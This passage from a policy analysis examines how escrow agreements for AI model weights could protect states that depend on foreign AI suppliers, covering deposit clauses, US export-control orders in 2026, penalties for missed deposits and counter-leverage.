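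Under the earlier terms, according to a summary by Lockwood, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's "research IP" (its confidential development methods) were to last until 2030 or until a panel verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Microsoft kept its rights to model weights, which weren't research IP. A similar clause would serve a beneficiary state badly, because the state's rights would end just as the models became most valuable, and when they ended would depend on a panel's reading of a disputed term.

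The April announcement doesn't mention the panel. It says that OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". This suggests that the companies preferred a fixed date to a capability test, although they haven't published their reasons.

Ordinary customers get much weaker promises. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave exactly 60 days for Opus 4.5, announcing on 23 November 2026 that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027. Its recent models have stayed on sale for a little over a year, with Opus 4.1 lasting twelve months and Sonnet 4.5 fourteen. The notice gives customers time to move to another model but no right to keep the old one.

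The notice period also doesn't bind everyone who sells the model. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run. GitHub dropped Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September after about a month's notice, though Anthropic won't retire Opus 4.6 before February 2027 (GitHub, 2026). A state that buys access through a reseller would need the reseller's promise as well.

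An escrow agreement could use these notices by requiring the developer to deposit a model on the day it announces the model's retirement. A ministry that still relied on the model would then have a copy before the live service ended.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic pledged to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and from then on those of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number, but it calls preserving weights a small, low-cost step.

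Anthropic's pledge to store old model weights means it should always be able to produce an old version, so it couldn't excuse a missed deposit by saying it had deleted the file. But the pledge covers only storage. Outsiders have no right to use the weights, no third party holds a copy, and the pledge ends if the company does, which is when a customer would most need a copy. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models available again at some point.

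### The clauses on 12 June 2026

Suppose a state and Anthropic had signed an agreement in late February 2026, after Opus 4.6 came out. Whenever the clause requires a new model, Anthropic has 30 days to deposit it and takes all 30. On 12 June, the day of the suspension, the deposit would have been as follows.

| Clause | Model in escrow | Time since release | Still on sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named version | Opus 4.6 | 18 weeks | yes |
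| Latest public release | Opus 4.7 | 8 weeks | yes |
| Generation before, counting releases | Opus 4.6 | 18 weeks | yes |
| Generation before, counting whole numbers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16 months | no |
| Within 7 index points | Opus 4.7 | 8 weeks | yes |
| Parity with citizens | Opus 4.7 | 8 weeks | yes |
| Parity with government | Mythos Preview, if agencies had it | about 2 months | unclear |

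Under the 30-day limit, Anthropic would have had until 27 June to deposit Opus 4.8, which came out on 28 May, and until 9 July to deposit Fable 5. The limit mattered more than the choice between a latest-release clause and parity with citizens, because both gave the same result.

On most rows, the deposit would have added nothing, because Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all stayed on sale. The one deposit no longer on sale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was much weaker than those three. Anthropic did retire Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 15 June, three days after the order, but it had announced that in April.

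Parity with the government is the possible exception. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it said the model was comparable to Mythos Preview in most cases, or somewhat stronger. A state with Mythos Preview in escrow could therefore have replaced much of what it lost in cyber defence, where Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the suspension stunted allies' capabilities. It is uncertain, however, whether government agencies were among the first users of Mythos Preview, whom Anthropic described as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It is also uncertain whether the order covered Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while Mayer Brown describes it as covering Anthropic's "Mythos and Fable models". If Mythos Preview stayed available to foreign partners, holding it in escrow would have added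 nothing.

An older deposit is little help when a government cuts off only the newest model. To have Fable 5 in escrow on 12 June, the parties would have needed a limit of three days, which wouldn't have left enough time to test the deposit.

But the result depends heavily on timing. If the same order had come on 12 July, the latest-release clause would have delivered Fable 5, since the deposit would have been due three days earlier. The previous-release clause would have delivered Opus 4.8, which would still have been on sale. The choice of clause would have made a large difference in July and almost none in June, so one episode can't show which clause is best.

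The deposits would also have been worth more if the cut-off had taken away the older models. Opus 4.7 scores about 5 points higher on Epoch's index than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model released by the end of that month. That gap is roughly four months of progress at the recent rate.

The June order could also have blocked a deposit. It required a licence for any export of the Fable and Mythos models, and the government lifted it on 30 June, nine days before the deposit of Fable 5 would have been due. If it had lasted ten days longer, Anthropic would have owed the beneficiary a deposit that it couldn't lawfully send abroad without a licence from its own government.

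## Whether the supplier would keep the deposit current in a dispute

An export order that delays one deposit by ten days is only a nuisance. But a government that expected a long dispute with the beneficiary could use the same power to stop deposits altogether, and it would have good reason to do that long before it cut off live access.

### How a deposit goes stale before a cut-off

The problem would develop roughly like this:

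1. The beneficiary's ministries use the live service, and a new copy of the model goes into escrow every quarter.
2. The supplier's government begins to expect a dispute. A recent copy in escrow would soften a cut-off, so the government tells the developer to hold back the next deposit.
3. The live service keeps running, so nothing triggers a release, and the key holders keep an ageing file sealed.
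4. The government cuts off live access, and the holders release a model much older than the agreement intended.

The relevant measure is therefore the model's age at release. If the last model deposited was *d* months old at the time, and the supplier deposited it *s* months before the cut-off, the beneficiary gets a model that is *d* + *s* months old. The agreed deposit interval *T* limits *s* only while the supplier keeps making deposits.

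Suppose the agreement calls for quarterly deposits of models one month old, and the last deposit came nine months before the cut-off. The released model is then ten months old. At the rates of progress used earlier, the comparison looks like this:

| | Deposits on schedule | Deposits stopped nine months before |
|---|---|---|
| Age at release | 1 to 4 months | 10 months |
| Index points behind the frontier | 1 to 5 | 12 |
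| Task length as a share of the frontier's, doubling every 4 months | 84% to 50% | 18% |
| The same, doubling every 196 days | 90% to 65% | 34% |
| Against open models that lag by 4 months | 0 to 3 months ahead | 6 months behind |
| Against open models that lag by 7 months | 3 to 6 months ahead | 3 months behind |
| Against open models that lag by 11 months | 7 to 10 months ahead | 1 month ahead |

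A four-week release procedure would eliminate even the one-month lead in the bottom row. A state that had accepted yearly deposits of six-month-old models, and received them on time, would have had a copy twelve months old on average. The supplier's nine months of inaction have removed most of the advantage of the better terms.

The supplier would lose very little by no longer updating the deposit. It would keep its revenue from the live service, and ordinary customers would notice nothing. Each missed deposit would also look minor, since three months of ageing is only about 3.5 index points, and the beneficiary would look petty if it threatened to leave the agreement over one late file. The supplier would also have plausible and sometimes true excuses, such as a failed test, a jailbreak it was still fixing or a government review.

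The developer may well want to keep the deposit current, but it can't if its government orders it to stop. In June Anthropic complied with an order it disagreed with, and said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided they use a transparent statutory process. So even a developer that objected to a particular order might accept the government's power to stop a deposit.

Governments also have reasons to keep deposits current. *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the United States should become the world's default supplier of AI before China can offer a credible alternative. It calls for an export programme focused on treaty allies and on swing states in the Global South. A government that followed this advice would not want to let an ally's guarantee lapse, because other customers would notice.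 But a government in a serious quarrel with one state may care less about what the others think, and a state that relies entirely on American AI is also easier to threaten.

### The government's hold on each update

When customers abroad use a hosted American model, its weights normally stay in the United States (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). With escrow abroad, the developer has to send weights out of the country each time it replaces the deposited model.

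That makes re-escrow easier to block than live access, at least legally. Since 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, has issued three advisory opinions that companies interpret to mean that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown. The June order treated remote use of a model as an export anyway, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. If a court agreed that export law doesn't cover remote use, the government could still try to control the weights. A developer might then be allowed to serve a foreign state but not to update its deposit.

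The United States did have a specific control on weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) added a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if their training had passed its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An old escrow deposit would therefore have been freed from control at about the time it stopped being worth having, while newer deposits still needed a licence. American developers might have avoided the problem, because the rule had an exception for companies based in the United States and some allied countries, unless they were exporting to states under an arms embargo.

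This control never had much effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it on 19 November 2026. The withdrawal removed ECCN 4E091, the export classification for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The official announcement from BIS (2026) covers only remote access to chips. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, adds that BIS deleted the definition of "model weights" from its regulations.

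As of December 2026, then, the United States has no standing licence requirement written specifically for model weights. That makes routine deposits easier but gives the beneficiary no protection in a dispute, because the government can impose a requirement on one company by letter. The June letter relied on two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
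- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

The first is an act of Congress, which an agency can't repeal, and the second is not among the deletions that Gayed lists. Courts may limit how far these powers reach. Mayer Brown describes the worldwide requirement, which covers foreign persons from every country, as unprecedented. But the deposit would be ageing during a lawsuit.

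A beneficiary could ask for permission in advance. The letter of 26 June dropped the licence requirement for named organisations, and a similar letter could name the escrow holders and cover future models as well as current ones. But a later letter could withdraw that permission. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the June restrictions were to last until BIS sent another letter. An exemption that only Congress could remove would be much stronger but much harder to get.

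Halting updates is also less provocative than attacking the deposit. The supplier's government can do it by withholding a licence, without stealing a file, pressuring a key holder or breaking a seal, and the holders' old copy stays unchanged.

The government may also be able to interfere with the old copy. Cyber Security News reports that the June letter also required a licence to move the models from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them within a foreign country. If a copy of Fable 5 had been in escrow in a neutral state that month, the holders would apparently have needed American permission to hand it over. They could physically have done so without permission, but would have risked American penalties. The agreement should therefore authorise release at the time of each deposit, so that nobody needs a second licence during a crisis.

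Encryption might not remove the need for an export licence. Section 734.18 of the US export regulations exempts some encrypted software and technology, but only if no third party has the means to decrypt it. Escrow depends on third parties who together can decrypt the deposit. Lawyers would have to work out whether holding one share of a key counts as having the means to decrypt it.

### Penalties for a missed deposit

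Four of the five remedies below can penalise delay, but only two of them clearly penalise a full cut-off as well:

| Remedy | Does it penalise delay? | Does it penalise a full cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic release after a missed deposit | Yes, but the penalty shrinks with time | Only by releasing the same old model |
| Money bond | Yes, if the supplier forfeits part of it for each missed deposit | Yes |
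| Deposit before a model goes on sale | Yes, if the beneficiary blocks sales until the deposit arrives | No |
| Custody abroad | No | No, but it protects the old copy |
| Counter-leverage | Yes, if the beneficiary can apply it in small amounts | Yes |

Automatic release is the most natural penalty, but the supplier would lose only an outdated model. Under the quarterly schedule, the next deposit is due when the old one is four months old. With a month's grace, the holders would release a five-month-old model. If open models trail by seven months, that model is two months ahead of anything the public can download. That lead disappears after two more months, so the penalty weakens with every week the supplier can prolong the dispute. The developer would still dislike the release, since rivals could study the model's design and anyone who obtained a copy could remove its safeguards.

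Automatic release also doesn't make the copy any newer. In the nine-month case, the beneficiary would get the file five months before the cut-off and so have time to install and test it, but on the day of the cut-off the beneficiary would still be running a ten-month-old model.

Once the holders have released the model, they can no longer threaten to release it, and the supplier has even less reason to resume deposits. If the escrow keeps the two latest versions, the holders could release the older one after the first missed deposit and hold back the newer one unless the supplier misses a second. A mistaken release would also do less harm, which matters because a beneficiary eager to get the weights might claim that a good deposit was defective. The holders would need the inspectors' test records to settle such claims.

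A money bond can be divided into amounts for each missed deposit, so it penalises delay directly. Its difficulty is that a government's gain from withholding deposits grows as a cut-off becomes likelier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the beneficiary having only a stale copy is worth $2 billion to the supplier's government in a dispute, and that the bond costs it $200 million. In a quiet year the government puts the chance of a cut-off at 5%, so withholding is worth $100 million to it and the bond is enough. When the chance rises to 50%, withholding is worth $1 billion. In symbols, the government withholds if

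*pG* > *F*,

where *p* is the chance of a cut-off, *G* the gain and *F* the forfeit. A bond that works when *p* is close to 1 has to be nearly as large as *G*, and few governments would agree to that.

The government would have to post the bond itself. A developer that posted it could lose a fortune for obeying a government order, so it would probably insist on an exemption for acts of its own government, which are the acts the bond is meant to deter. The money would also have to be held where the government couldn't freeze it. Even if the bond fails to deter, the beneficiary can still spend the forfeited money on chips or on another developer's model.

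Requiring the deposit before a model goes on sale would have helped substantially in June. Fable 5 would have been in escrow by 9 June, three days before the order, although the holders might then have needed a licence to release it. The rule helps much less in the nine-month case, where the copy would be nine months old or slightly older, instead of ten months old.

This rule's main strength is that a breach is obvious, because any model on sale but not in escrow is already late. The beneficiary could respond by barring sales of that model in its territory until the deposit arrives. The developer would lose revenue at once, but the beneficiary's firms would lose access to the newest model. A small country would probably harm itself more than it harmed the developer. Several beneficiaries acting together, or a market the size of the European Union, might put more pressure on the developer.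 Developers would object to sending out the weights of an unreleased model, because they are the most valuable thing a thief could take from them.

Storing the model outside the supplier's territory protects the existing copy from seizure, but it makes it easier for the supplier's government to stop updates, because each new copy has to cross a border. A vault inside the supplier's country would avoid most export questions, but the government could seize it or lock the holders out. The parties could use both, with a copy at home that the developer updates at every release and a somewhat older one abroad. In a serious dispute, the beneficiary should expect to get only the copy abroad.

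### Counter-leverage

A beneficiary could also respond to late deposits by withholding something the supplier needs. A country that makes chip equipment could slow servicing or delay export licences for new machines. A country that hosts American data centres, perhaps under a deal that trades computing power for access, could refuse permission to expand them. Such measures can be small and reversible, so they could be a proportionate response to a single missed deposit, unlike a threat to leave the whole agreement.

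The supplier's government can also retaliate, and recent US rules give it more ways to do so. The November rule applies to whoever holds the chips after export, including foreign data centre operators, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can need new American authorisation if their use changes. For now the rule covers data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries such as China. A beneficiary that ran its deposit only for its own ministries would not trigger it. But the rule shows that Washington claims authority over chips even after export, and the beneficiary needs such chips to run the deposit.

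The countries whose licences changed in November also had little say in it. Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates to the five countries the rule covers, and BIS can name more later. According to WilmerHale, the announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. A state that had negotiated carefully with the Commerce Department might find that other agencies were making the decision.

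### Months to find another source

None of these penalties can force a determined government to keep a deposit current. But the deposit does give a state that relies on it some months to find another source of AI.

Suppose a service can manage with a model up to *M* months old. The last deposit is *d* months old when it arrives, so it stays good enough for another *M* − *d* months. If the supplier then stops depositing, the beneficiary sees the first missed deposit after *T* months. From that day it has

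*M* − *d* − *T*

months before the model in escrow becomes too old, whenever the cut-off comes. With a tolerance of twelve months and quarterly deposits of one-month-old models, that is eight months.

The formula does not depend on how long the supplier delays. In the nine-month case, the supplier misses its first deposit six months before the cut-off, so the beneficiary has six months of warning with live access, then two months on the released model. If the supplier instead keeps up its deposits and cuts access just before the next one is due, the beneficiary has no warning, but the released model is only four months old and has eight months left. The supplier therefore has trouble withholding both a fresh copy and a warning.

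For a missed deposit to serve as a useful warning, the beneficiary must respond to the first late one, even though deposits can be late for many innocent reasons. The holders must also release the model quickly, since a four-week procedure would leave ministries without AI for the first month of a cut-off. Releasing the older copy after the first missed deposit would help, because the state could have it running before a cut-off. Inspectors must also catch token deposits, because a supplier that delivered a slightly retrained old model every quarter would let the escrowed model fall behind without giving any warning.

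The result also depends on the deposit schedule. With yearly deposits of six-month-old models and the same twelve-month tolerance, the formula gives minus six months, so the state could have no usable model on the day of the cut-off. With an eighteen-month tolerance, it gives zero for this schedule and fourteen months for the quarterly one. Services that never need a newer model, such as routine translation, could run on the old copy for years if the chips lasted. But if the cyber centre can tolerate a model no more than three months old, even quarterly deposits guarantee it nothing.

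Eight months is probably enough for a tax office to test its software on an open-weight model or sign with a developer in another country, since another American developer would be a poor choice if Washington were behind the cut-off. It is far too short to build a frontier programme, which Leicht thinks would take middle powers four years even if they worked together. The Stanford–Carnegie memo expects states to seek foreign access while building some capacity at home. That fits well with using escrow to cover a switch to another model, because a state that had already chosen and tested a second source could move to it in weeks.

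### Leverage and assurance together

A sceptic can accept all this and still think the parties are working on the wrong problem. If the beneficiary state can hurt the supplier badly enough, the supplier will maintain both the live service and the deposit, and nobody will need the escrow. If it can't, the supplier will let the deposit lapse as soon as relations turn bad. On this view, when the parties don't trust each other, mutual dependence protects the state more than written assurances do. Leicht has a similar worry about Europe's weak bargaining power, though he was writing about live access.

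The argument is weakest for states between these two extremes. A country might have enough leverage to deter the supplier from delaying a deposit, but too little to prevent a cut-off over something the supplier's government considers vital. Leverage also works slowly. If a halt in servicing chip machines takes six months to hurt the other side, a state whose benefits office stopped working on the first day will probably give in long before then. If the escrowed model stayed usable for eight months, the state could wait for the pressure to work, and the supplier would have to take its threat more seriously from the start. Leverage can also keep the deposits coming.

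Combining the two helps least where a state has nothing the supplier needs. A poorer country that promised never to build frontier AI and runs the released model on American chips would get its months of warning and continued service. But it would have no way to win back live access in that time, so it would have to use the time to find another supplier.
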